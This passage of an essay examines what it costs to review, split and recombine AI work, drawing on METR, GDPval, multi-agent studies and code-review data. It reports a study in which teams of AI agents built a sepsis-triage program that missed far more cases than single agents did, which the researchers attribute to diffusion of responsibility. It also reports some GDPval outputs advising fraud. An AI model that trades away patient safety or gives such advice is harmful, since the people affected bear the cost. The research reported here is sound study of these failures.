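- It treats every retry as having the same chance of success. In METR's tests, though, GPT-5 failed some tasks every time. If the 60 per cent of failures are tasks that the system can't do at all, trying again is a waste. A company that tried once and then gave the failures to a person would spend about $5,500 per task, so it would save only $500.
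- Those failures may also be the expensive ones. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), on the automation of governance reviews, warns that a success rate on routine cases doesn't reveal whether the remaining cases cost more than average to handle.
- The horizon comes from tasks that a computer can score. METR reports that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. If the effective horizon for such work were half as long, the one-week task would cost about $8,400.
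- It assumes that eight hours of review catches every failure, and puts no price on the time everyone else spends waiting.

At a 27-hour horizon, the two options are close enough that any of these factors could change which is better. At a five-hour horizon, none of them would have made a single unreviewed week of work the better option, and the sensible choice was to split the week or give it to a person.

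### Signs of chains in how people use AI

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of their model. For this, they needed to know which steps AI could do, which steps people used it for, and what order the steps came in.

Their larger dataset is O\*NET, a US government database that breaks more than 850 occupations into roughly 18,000 tasks. They identified the tasks AI could do from an earlier study, in which people judged whether a language model would at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. They identified the tasks people used AI for from Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with the chatbot Claude to O\*NET tasks. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order.

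A second dataset avoids that problem. The American Productivity & Quality Center, a business research organisation, lists the steps in processes such as procurement and order management, in the order practitioners say they carry them out. The lists cover 13,482 steps in 525 groups of processes. They do not show which steps are done with AI, so the researchers gave each step the labels of the most similar O\*NET task. Many steps had no good match, which left only 4 per cent marked as done with AI, compared with 13 per cent in O\*NET.

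The first prediction is that steps done with AI come in unbroken runs. The average run is 1.45 steps long in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages are higher than in 1,000 random reshuffles of the same steps, so the clustering is unlikely to be chance. But the runs are still very short. An average of 1.45 means that more than half are a single step, and runs as long as the ten-step chain in the example above must be rare.

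The second prediction is that similar tasks in different occupations should be more likely to go to AI where the tasks beside them do. Among 10,708 O\*NET tasks, AI is 11 percentage points more likely to do a task when it also does the one immediately before or after. The difference shrinks to between four and six points within the same family of occupations or the same kind of activity. Under those stricter comparisons, tasks two places away make no clear difference, which fits the short runs, since such tasks will seldom be part of the same chain. The business processes had too few comparable steps for this test.

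The third prediction is that jobs use AI less when the steps it can do are scattered. In the model, a job might have two steps that AI does fairly well, each taking eight minutes by hand or six minutes to review, with a reliability of 0.7, and two that it does badly, each taking a person six minutes. If the good and bad steps alternate, AI isn't worth using, and the job takes 28 minutes. If the two good steps are next to each other, one review can cover both, and the job takes about 24 minutes.

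To test this, the researchers measured how dispersed the suitable steps were in each occupation or process, controlling for the share of steps AI could do. In the business processes, a one standard deviation increase in dispersion is associated with a share of AI-executed steps that is 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. In O\*NET, the estimates have the predicted sign but are close to zero and not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a significant effect in O\*NET, but it used a narrower set of labels to control for AI's abilities than to measure dispersion, so its estimate probably mixed the effects of the two. The researchers suggest that the effect appears where practitioners recorded the order of the steps and weakens where a language model had to guess it. This explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the third prediction resting on a narrow set of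 processes with borrowed labels.

Because a model generated the order of the tasks, the researchers checked how far they could rely on it. Their conclusions stayed the same across ten different prompts and when they dropped tasks that people rarely perform. They also had the model order steps whose true order was known, taken from the business processes and from eight logs that computers recorded as the work happened. The model recovered much of the real sequence.

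A bigger weakness is that none of the data records reviews. Anthropic's labels separate tasks that people automate from tasks they do with AI, but not in the chain model's sense, so the researchers combined the two. An analyst who used Claude for the data and then for the analysis, and checked both, would look the same as one who checked only the analysis. Similar tasks also tend to be next to each other in any sensible list, so two writing tasks in a row may both go to AI because AI is good at writing, not because the worker is saving a review. The controls can only partly rule this out. The researchers call the results associations, not causal effects.

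The tests therefore support the claim that people use AI for neighbouring steps more often than would happen by chance, but they can't show how many reviews anyone has dropped.

### A longer chain still ends with a person

If the chain model is right, firms will review AI work less often and in larger pieces as AI becomes more reliable. A company that reviews every table and calculation today would move to reviewing whole sections, and later only the finished deliverable. Nothing in the model would lead it to give the AI a standing goal instead.

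Every chain in the model ends with a review before anyone accepts the output, and the firm can't skip it. Higher reliability doesn't eliminate reviews either. At a reliability of 0.999, the best chain is about 1,000 steps long, after which a person should review the result. As a chain grows beyond that length, the chance that every step is right keeps falling and the expected human time rises without limit. A standing goal has no last step, so the formula gives no cost for it.

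The model also depends on being able to discard failures. An analyst can reject a wrong report and have the system try again, losing only some time, but a firm can't start over after a system with a standing goal sends 5,000 customers the wrong discount. Retries make long chains cheap in the model because they let a firm tolerate a system that fails most of the time. Without retries, the firm bears the damage from each failure.

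Becker and Murphy's result is that work should be divided into fewer, larger pieces when coordination costs more. This also supports having fewer reviews but not removing the last one, since a person can still reject a larger piece. A firm that wants to remove the last review too needs a different reason, such as that waiting for a person to respond would do more harm than the mistakes that person would catch.

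## What it costs to split a goal and reassemble the results

Dividing a week of AI work into five one-day tasks looked cheap partly because the calculation left out the cost of splitting the work and reassembling the results. That cost depends mostly on how strongly the pieces affect each other, which depends on where the organisation divides the work.

### Where to make the cuts

If any piece of a job can affect any other, *n* pieces have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could interact. Five pieces have 10 such pairs, and twenty have 190. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 software in the 1960s, used this formula to help explain why adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

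Most jobs have far fewer real interactions. For example, the twenty pieces might form four groups of five. If every piece interacts with every other piece in its group, but each pair of groups has only one agreed connection, there are 10 interactions inside each group and six between groups, for a total of 46 instead of 190.

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) calls a system *nearly decomposable* when interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. His example is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Cubicles in the same room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. In the short run, each room's temperature changes almost independently of the others, and in the long run the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures.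 Similarly, a job divides cleanly when people working on one piece rarely need to know about the others, and need only a summary when they do.

The obvious way to divide a task is often a bad one. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program. The first followed the order of the work, with separate modules for reading, rearranging, sorting and printing the text. Most of these modules relied on how the program stored its lines, so a programmer who changed the storage had to change them too. In the second, each module hid a design decision from the rest, so changing the storage meant changing only one module.

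The analyst divides the work into data, analysis and report, following the order in which it is done. All three pieces rely on the definition of a cancellation, so if the head of sales changes that definition, the analyst has to redo all three.

Teams can keep some design decisions to themselves only if everyone agrees on the rest beforehand. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, in *Design Rules* (2000), treat this agreement as an investment. Architects first decide what the modules are, how they connect and how to test them together. Separate teams can then improve their own modules without consulting each other, as happened with IBM's System/360 computers. But these rules take time to write and are hard to change once many modules depend on them, so they may not be worth the effort for a one-off report.

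### What happened when people did the pieces

In *Break It Down* (2015), Cheng, Teevan and colleagues measured the effect of splitting very simple tasks. Each of the 110 people they recruited online did one kind of task both whole and in pieces. The tasks were adding up a ten-item receipt, sorting seven lines of text, and transcribing about 30 seconds of audio. In the divided version of the receipt task, people saw one item at a time and entered a running total, which took about 42 seconds longer than adding up the whole receipt at once.

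The divided tasks took longer, but people made fewer mistakes, and 77 per cent preferred the pieces when asked about difficulty. Transcription took about as long either way, perhaps because people given the whole recording already paused it themselves. The researchers had worked out the divisions in advance, and the same person did all the pieces of a task, so nobody had to explain anything to a colleague. The extra time therefore leaves out most of the work that splitting a task creates for an organisation.

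More complex work can also benefit from being divided well. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014) describes a study in which 22 experts in user research, design and web development formed six teams, each starting from a rough sketch. Some teams followed a sequence of linked tasks, with software managing the hand-offs. The others had the same software but organised themselves within one large block of time. Retelny, who presented the results, reported that the structured teams worked for an average of 13 hours and 2 minutes, compared with 23 hours and 47 minutes for the self-managed teams. Even the slowest structured team needed fewer hours than the fastest self-managed team. The difference is large, though the sample was only six teams.

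In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine studied 22 workers in six teams that used workflows for complex web development, drawing on chat logs, survey answers and the work itself. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often kept them from changing the plan as they learned more. For example, a designer with fixed instructions may have to build the original sketch even if user research shows that it solves the wrong problem. Dividing work in advance saves time only to the extent that the person dividing it foresaw what the job would involve.

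Ought (2020), a nonprofit research organisation, tried a more extreme division in its work on *factored cognition*, the study of whether people who each see only a little context can do complex thinking together. Participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. They did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones when there were no supporting steps to judge, but did better with one or two levels of supporting steps.

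Participants' judgements varied so much that the result depended on how the researchers combined them. Breaking the argument up helped people find implausible steps, but it was still hard to decide how much weight to give each person's answer when reassembling the results.

### The Boeing 787

Boeing's 787 airliner shows how expensive reassembly can become. On earlier aircraft, Boeing did much of the detailed design itself and gave suppliers drawings to build from. For the 787, it had suppliers in several countries design and build large sections, which were supposed to arrive nearly complete so that Boeing could join them in a few days.

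The first sections of the 787 arrived with parts and wiring missing, and Boeing's workers had to finish them during final assembly. In July 2009 Boeing agreed to pay about $580 million for the South Carolina factory where one supplier, Vought, made fuselage sections. The next month it announced a $2.5 billion charge for the first three aircraft, which had needed so much rework and modification that Boeing no longer expected to sell them. The first customer received its 787 in September 2011, more than three years late.

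Outsourcing was one of several causes. The aircraft also used new materials on an unusual scale, fasteners were in short supply, and Boeing's machinists went on strike in 2008. Still, Boeing's purchase of the factory is close to what Hart's theory of ownership would predict. Boeing had given suppliers decisions that its contracts couldn't fully specify, and it paid to get some of them back when the pieces didn't arrive as planned.

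### One AI agent or a team

An AI system can now divide a job, assign the pieces to other AI systems and combine the results. Drexler expects this coordination to cost less as the systems learn to direct each other. Several research groups have compared teams of AI agents with a single agent doing the same job, and the outcome depends heavily on the job.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements. It compared one agent with four kinds of team, using the same tools and instructions and a matched limit on total steps. The table shows how much the teams' success rates differed from a single agent's on five of the six sets of tasks.

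| Type of work | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

On financial analysis, the best kind of team of agents raised the success rate from 35 to 63 per cent. A team could search the news and company filings at the same time, while a single agent searched them one after the other and ran out of steps before it had covered enough.

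The Minecraft tasks had to be done step by step. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. One team split the job among three agents, which added messages but no useful work. The first agent handled the recipe, the second checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and the third did the crafting.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. They tested models from 2025, and single agents have improved a great deal since. If the pattern still holds, using a team now does less to improve accuracy on many of these tasks.

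Many comparisons also overstate the benefit of teams by giving them more attempts than single models. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies to separate the value of agents talking to each other from the value of extra computation. In one study, a single attempt was right 67 per cent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a majority vote among five separate attempts 74.7 per cent. Across the nine studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points below single models that had several attempts or a comparable budget. When every agent has the same evidence, discussion adds no new evidence but can persuade an agent to abandon a correct answer.

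Programming is harder to divide because two pieces of code can each look right and still not work together. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had two agents write different parts of the same program component in 51 tasks. The agents couldn't talk to each other or see how the component stored its data, and their instructions pushed them towards incompatible ways of storing it. With detailed specifications, their combined code passed 58 per cent of tests, compared with 89 per cent for a single agent. With almost no specification, the pair's code passed 25 per cent and the single agent's 56 per cent.

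Better specifications therefore helped both arrangements but didn't close the gap. Giving the full specification to a third agent that merged the two halves did close it, bringing the pass rate back to 89 per cent. Reports listing the conflicts between the halves added nothing. The experiment made conflict unusually likely, so the gap may be smaller in practice. But even the successful merge is poor evidence for dividing the work, since three agents only matched what one could do with the same specification.

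Letting agents communicate doesn't reliably solve the problem. *CooperBench* (2026) gave pairs of agents two programming tasks and found that they succeeded less often than one agent doing both. Success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30 with four. An extra task for each new agent would explain some of the decline, but if each agent had succeeded independently at the rate implied by the pairs, success would have fallen only to about 57 and 47 per cent.

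Having agents work in turn helps more. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), agents received contradictory requirements for the same code, and tests to check their work. A single agent given all the requirements succeeded 98 per cent of the time, while agents working in parallel, each on its own requirements, succeeded 38 per cent of the time. In a related comparison, having one agent finish before handing the code to the next recovered much of the lost performance with a similar amount of computing. Giving both agents a second turn used much more computing and didn't raise their joint success rate. However, working in turn gives up the time that parallel work was meant to save.

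Splitting a goal can save substantial time when the pieces are independent. In *RoboTeam* (2026), AI agents controlled groups of robot arms. Single agents and teams completed about the same number of tasks, but on tasks that both finished, the teams were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast in the median case. With the largest groups of robots, the median task took a single agent 22 hours and a hierarchical team 5.5 hours. The teams used more computing than the single agents. Another system, which created helpers only when there was work to share, was somewhat slower than the full teams but used only slightly more than half as much computing as they did.

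Office work is seldom as easy to divide as work shared among robot arms. *SquidAgent* (2026) notes that parallel systems often gain less speed than expected and can be slower than sequential ones. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) found this on web tasks made up mostly of consecutive steps, where the managing agent's work added to the delay, although its teams did better on long tasks. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a team scored 41.5 per cent on web search, compared with 32.3 per cent for the strongest single agent, but only 10 per cent on tasks where several agents had to edit one document.

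### Does a shared protocol make joining cheap?

*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) argues that AI changes how the cost of joining pieces grows. In older software, engineers often had to build a separate connection between each pair of services, so the number of connections grew roughly with the square of the number of services. If every service follows one shared protocol, each needs only one connection, and the total grows in proportion to the number of services. A company with 20 services would maintain 20 connections instead of as many as 190, and a twenty-first service would add one instead of 20. Klein and Wieczorek expect this to favour small, specialised suppliers over large firms.

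Their model also includes the cost of checking that the combined result is right. For a job that involves *k* services, this cost is

*b* × *k*^γ + *d* × *q* × *k*²,

where the first term covers checks on each service's own work and the second covers checks that the services' results agree. The share of services whose results depend on each other is *q*, while *b* and *d* set the price of the two kinds of check. If firms can reuse the same tests across many jobs, γ is below 1 and the first term grows slowly.

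The second term can undo the saving. If *b* and *d* are $1, γ is 0.5 and *q* is 0.2, checking a job costs about $7 when it involves five services and about $84 when it involves 20. A protocol lets two services exchange a table of customers, but doesn't ensure that both define "customer" the same way. Klein and Wieczorek accept this limit and expect their arrangement to fail where results depend closely on each other, as in core financial ledgers.

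Nobody has yet tested the claim directly. Under Klein and Wieczorek's model, adding a service should cost about the same however many already exist, and coordination cost per task should stay roughly stable as the number grows. They propose checking these predictions against companies' engineering records but leave that to future work. Their early evidence is anecdotal and includes the ease of connecting new tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI systems to software. They founded a company that builds infrastructure for this market.

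*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) is the closest thing to a test. It covers messages and file use in 1,902 runs by teams of AI coding agents. On one task, the number of messages grew in proportion to *n*^1.92, where *n* is the number of agents, so doubling the team nearly quadrupled the messages. That held between two and eight agents, and much of the growth came from early introductions. On a longer task, teams of four averaged 21 messages, while teams of eight and sixteen both averaged 47, because the largest teams switched to addressing everyone at once.

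Shared files had some of the effect that Klein and Wieczorek expect from a protocol. When agents each held part of a specification, requiring them to coordinate through files made total coordination grow much closer to linearly with *n*, and eight-agent teams produced 42 per cent less text. On a task where agents already passed their work along in files, the same requirement increased the amount of text by 10 per cent. These results cover messages and files in small programming tasks, not engineers' hours at a company, so they support only part of the claim.

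One failure in the same experiments, on an eight-step invoice calculation, shows why easy communication isn't enough. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight, in which each agent had one step, failed all ten. Every failure concerned whether to round the figures at each step or once at the end. The agents discussed rounding in every run and never agreed. In the smaller teams, one agent handled both of the steps where the problem arose.

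### When no agent is responsible for the whole

A team can also miss problems that a single agent would have dealt with. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

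Teams made more dangerous compromises than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and at most five for the two least capable. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't infer from one task how a team will behave on another, even with the same model.

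Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another AI model read the records to check whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 percentage points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only four points higher after adjusting for those three behaviours. This is good evidence but not proof, because the researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random and the explanation worked less well for the news task.

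Reviewing each programmer's work before accepting it didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. The reviewers were AI agents, so people might have done better. Still, the result is a warning for any company that reviews work piece by piece, because reviewers can approve every piece without anyone running the finished product.

Naming a safety lead worked better. The manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the complete system and let that agent change any file. The most reliable arrangement combined this with a written safety specification for the whole team, and usually brought the results close to a single agent's. By contrast, Destefanis and Aste found no reliable benefit from telling one agent that it was the coordinator, a role with little specific duty or authority to fix other agents' work. Srinivasan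 and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

### What people still have to decide

Even a perfectly coordinated team couldn't have both stayed within the budget and caught 95 per cent of cases in the sepsis task. In the test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500, so a program that stayed within the budget could treat at most 14 patients and would miss at least half the cases. Catching 95 per cent would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. Somebody has to decide how much to spend to avoid a missed case. In the experiment the agents decided, and their decision depended on how many of them were working on the task.

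An AI system can divide work among other agents without making that kind of decision, provided it reports the conflict before it starts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegating a job transfers authority and responsibility as well as splitting up the work. The paper proposes a framework but doesn't test it experimentally. The framework distinguishes tasks by whether success is a matter of preference, whether anyone can verify the result and whether anyone can undo it. Where success is a matter of preference, a person usually has to say what they want. Sending an email or making a trade calls for stricter limits than drafting an email, because nobody can take it back.

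For the cancellation report, people would still have to decide what counts as a cancellation, which records the agents may read and whether the agents may contact customers. The company would also need someone accountable for the result. Most of these decisions come before the work starts and don't require anyone to review the pieces. In the original example, the analyst still spent 45 minutes specifying the report when handing it over whole, and much of that time would go on questions like these.

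Other questions come up only during the work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that in uncertain situations, AI systems should call on people when a problem arises instead of stopping at fixed checkpoints. This would save a lot of waiting, but it depends on the agents recognising which decisions aren't theirs. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if agents carry out any request that breaks no explicit rule, they can pass a misunderstanding down a long chain of delegation without questioning it. The agents building the invoice calculation did notice that they disagreed about rounding, but they had nobody to ask in the experiment. Someone who knew the full specification could have settled the question in a minute.

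## What it costs to review what AI produces

Someone who knows the specification can settle a question about rounding in a minute. Judging a finished piece of work takes longer, and much of the argument over integration cost depends on how much longer. Demirer and colleagues argue for fewer checkpoints on the assumption that a final review takes the same time however many steps came before it. Catalini and colleagues expect reviewing to stay expensive as AI work gets cheaper. In the best measurements from office work, reviewing AI's output and redoing its failures used up most of the time that AI saved.

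### Office work that ends in a deliverable

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from tasks that experts in 44 occupations supplied from their own jobs. The experts had an average of 14 years' experience. Each task produces a deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other experts in the same occupation compared the AI model's version with a human one without being told which was which.

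On the 220 tasks that OpenAI analysed most closely, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do the work. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, making it 90 times as fast. But a reviewer needed 109 minutes to judge the result, and preferred GPT-5's version only 39 per cent of the time.

Suppose a person tries the model once, reviews the output, and does the whole task by hand if the output isn't good enough. The expected time is

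*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the time the person needs to do the task, and *w* the win rate, which is how often the reviewer prefers the model's version. For GPT-5 this comes to 4.5 + 109 + 246, or about 360 minutes. The person finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without AI.

The person could also try up to *n* times before giving up. The expected time is then

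(*M* + *R*) × (1 − (1 − *w*)^*n*)/*w* + (1 − *w*)^*n* × *H*.

With many tries this approaches (*M* + *R*)/*w*, which has the same form as the reviewing time in Demirer and colleagues' model. For GPT-5 it is about 291 minutes.

| Model | Win rate | Speed without review | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
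| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o is the fastest model in the table and the least useful. Each attempt takes about 113 minutes, nearly all of it review, and saves 404 minutes if it succeeds, so an attempt is worth making only if the chance of success is above 113/404, or about 28 per cent. GPT-4o's success rate was well below that, so people who reviewed its work properly would have finished sooner without it. A model's own speed hardly matters. If GPT-5 had taken no time at all, the gain from one attempt would have risen only from 1.12 to 1.14.

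Models have since become much better at these tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 per cent of comparisons. If ties count as successes and the other times stay as they were for GPT-5, one try takes about 175 minutes, which is 2.3 times as fast as working without AI. Review would take up 62 per cent of that time, compared with 30 per cent for GPT-5. Using a model that never failed would be only 3.6 times as fast as working without AI, because someone would still spend 109 minutes checking each deliverable. Halving the review time for GPT-5.5 would make the work 3.4 times as fast, so a company that already has a model this good would gain nearly as much from that as from a perfect model.

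Newer results can't be used in the formula. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks current models by Elo, a rating that compares them with each other. The rating doesn't measure how often an expert would accept their work or how long the expert would take to decide.

The 109 minutes are also only a rough guide to how long a manager would take. The graders were reading each task for the first time, whereas the head of sales who ordered a report already knows what it is for. But the graders could compare the AI's work with a human version, which the head of sales won't have. Patwardhan and colleagues note that they left out the time needed to review the expert's own work, which makes that work look cheaper than it is.

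The formula also treats every loss as a failure, though work can lose a comparison and still be useful. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar". In about 29 per cent of the ratings, they judged the work bad or catastrophic. If a person redid only that work, using GPT-5 would make the job about 2.2 times as fast.

Roughly 3 per cent of the losses, or fewer than two in every 100 deliverables, were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. At the wages OpenAI used, trying GPT-5 once saves an average of $54 per task. Reviewers who missed one in ten of the catastrophic outputs would cancel those savings if each miss cost about $30,000.

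### Programmers and their AI tools

There is more data on reviewing in programming than in any other kind of work, because most projects already have a formal review step. A programmer submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, and someone with authority over the project either merges it into the main version or rejects it. On open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, the people with that authority are called maintainers.

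*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers were allowed to use AI. The study followed 16 developers working on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

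METR also labelled screen recordings to find out how developers spent their time. When they could use AI, they spent about 9 per cent of it reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, and 4 per cent waiting for it. On a task that took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that would be about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and five of waiting. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, so they spent much of the reviewing time on suggestions they rejected. Three-quarters of the developers reported reading every line the AI wrote.

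These developers knew their code so well that doing a task was often quicker than explaining it and checking the result. The slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. So reviewing takes the longest, relative to doing the work, for the people best qualified to review. A company faces the same problem if it wants the analyst to check AI's work because the analyst is good at the job.

The tools in that trial are now old. METR's February follow-up (METR, 2026) reported data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial and 4 per cent less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and estimates a time saving of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks where developers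 had expected AI to help a lot.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers wouldn't take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. This makes integration cost hard to measure, because a person who supervises several agents divides each hour among them.

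Surveys give much larger numbers. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. AI very probably saves programmers time now, but these studies don't establish how much of the saving is left after careful review.

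### Would a maintainer accept it?

Whether review is worth its cost depends on what reviewers find. In March, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three open-source projects judge 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written each one. All the changes had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgements. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't fix the original problem.

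The gap greatly affects estimates of what AI can do alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon on these tasks of about 50 minutes when judged by the automated tests, but about eight minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again, so METR doesn't present the result as a limit on what AI can do.

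To adjust for inconsistency, METR also gave the maintainers human-written changes that the same projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. A reviewer's rejection is therefore weak evidence that a change is bad, and a company that buys human review is paying partly for disagreement about style.

FrontierCode, a newer benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is meant to measure what maintainers want. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that models can already write correct code, and that the useful question is whether a maintainer would merge it. Epoch AI explains how an earlier version of the benchmark works in *FrontierCode 1.1*. An AI agent works alone on a real issue from an open-source project. The result is then checked against hidden tests and a maintainer's written criteria, which cover style and project conventions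 as well as whether the change works.

In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in its comparison. If a company's work were as hard as the benchmark's, a reviewer would reject about half of what one of the best public models submitted. Human programmers can't be expected to score 100 per cent by this standard either, given how many merged changes METR's maintainers rejected, so the score doesn't mean the model is half as good as a person.

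### Who reads the changes that agents write

Maintainers in an experiment read every change because they are paid to, but in ordinary projects, many changes written by AI agents get no recorded human review.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares AI agents' pull requests with people's in the same open-source projects. About 71 per cent of the agents' pull requests had some recorded review, a slightly higher share than of the people's. But AI agents did much of the reviewing.

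| Who reviewed it | Pull requests by agents | Pull requests by people |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents only | 58% | 53% |
| People and AI | 34% | 22% |
| People only | 8% | 25% |

Together, these figures mean that a person left a recorded review on only about 30 per cent of the agents' pull requests. People probably looked at a larger share, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting.

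On agents' pull requests, 26 per cent of people's review comments were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2 per cent on pull requests by people. A reviewer who would once have explained a problem to a colleague now often tells an agent to fix it. This may be quicker, but the reviewer then has to specify the repair.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of AI agents' pull requests with no review fell from over 50 per cent to roughly 12 per cent by February 2026, close to the rate of about 14 per cent for people's pull requests. This suggests that projects haven't stopped checking AI's work, though it doesn't establish that people do the checking. Agents' pull requests also took less time to merge than people's in every month of the data, perhaps because they were smaller or simpler, or because reviewers were less careful.

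A recorded approval doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the work. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology start-up, privately asked the company's two engineers whether they read every changed line of the agents' work. Larger studies can't do that, so they have to treat an approval after a quick glance the same as one after an hour's reading.

Merge rates have a similar weakness. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that facts about the submitter predicted merging better than anything else it measured, for both people and agents. Maintainers merge work from contributors they trust. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) also treats merging as partly a social decision. A lower merge rate for agents therefore reflects both worse code and less trust, and a higher rate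 could mean that maintainers have stopped reviewing closely.

Companies may be under more strain than open-source projects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized company that had committed in mid-2025 to doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Code arrived faster than people there could check it.

The largest figures come from Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams and so benefits when managers believe that AI has created problems they can't see. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses two years of data from 22,000 developers whose employers use the company's platform. It reports that the median review time has risen fivefold, that 31 per cent more pull requests are merged without any review, and that bugs per developer are up 54 per cent.

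A second Faros article, *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?*, divides the delay into two parts. The median wait for a first review was 157 per cent longer, and the median time in review was 442 per cent longer. A pull request that used to wait two hours and spend one hour in review would now wait about five hours and spend nearly five and a half in review.

These percentages compare low and high levels of AI adoption, so other differences between those teams or periods could explain some of the change. They also measure elapsed time, not effort. A pull request may spend five hours in review but get only ten minutes of attention, with the rest spent waiting for replies. Faros' figures are therefore better evidence that reviewers have become a bottleneck than that each review takes five times the effort.

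### More security flaws than people can check

The largest public backlog of unreviewed AI work is in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had checked only about 6,000. Anthropic said the bottleneck was its human capacity to validate findings.

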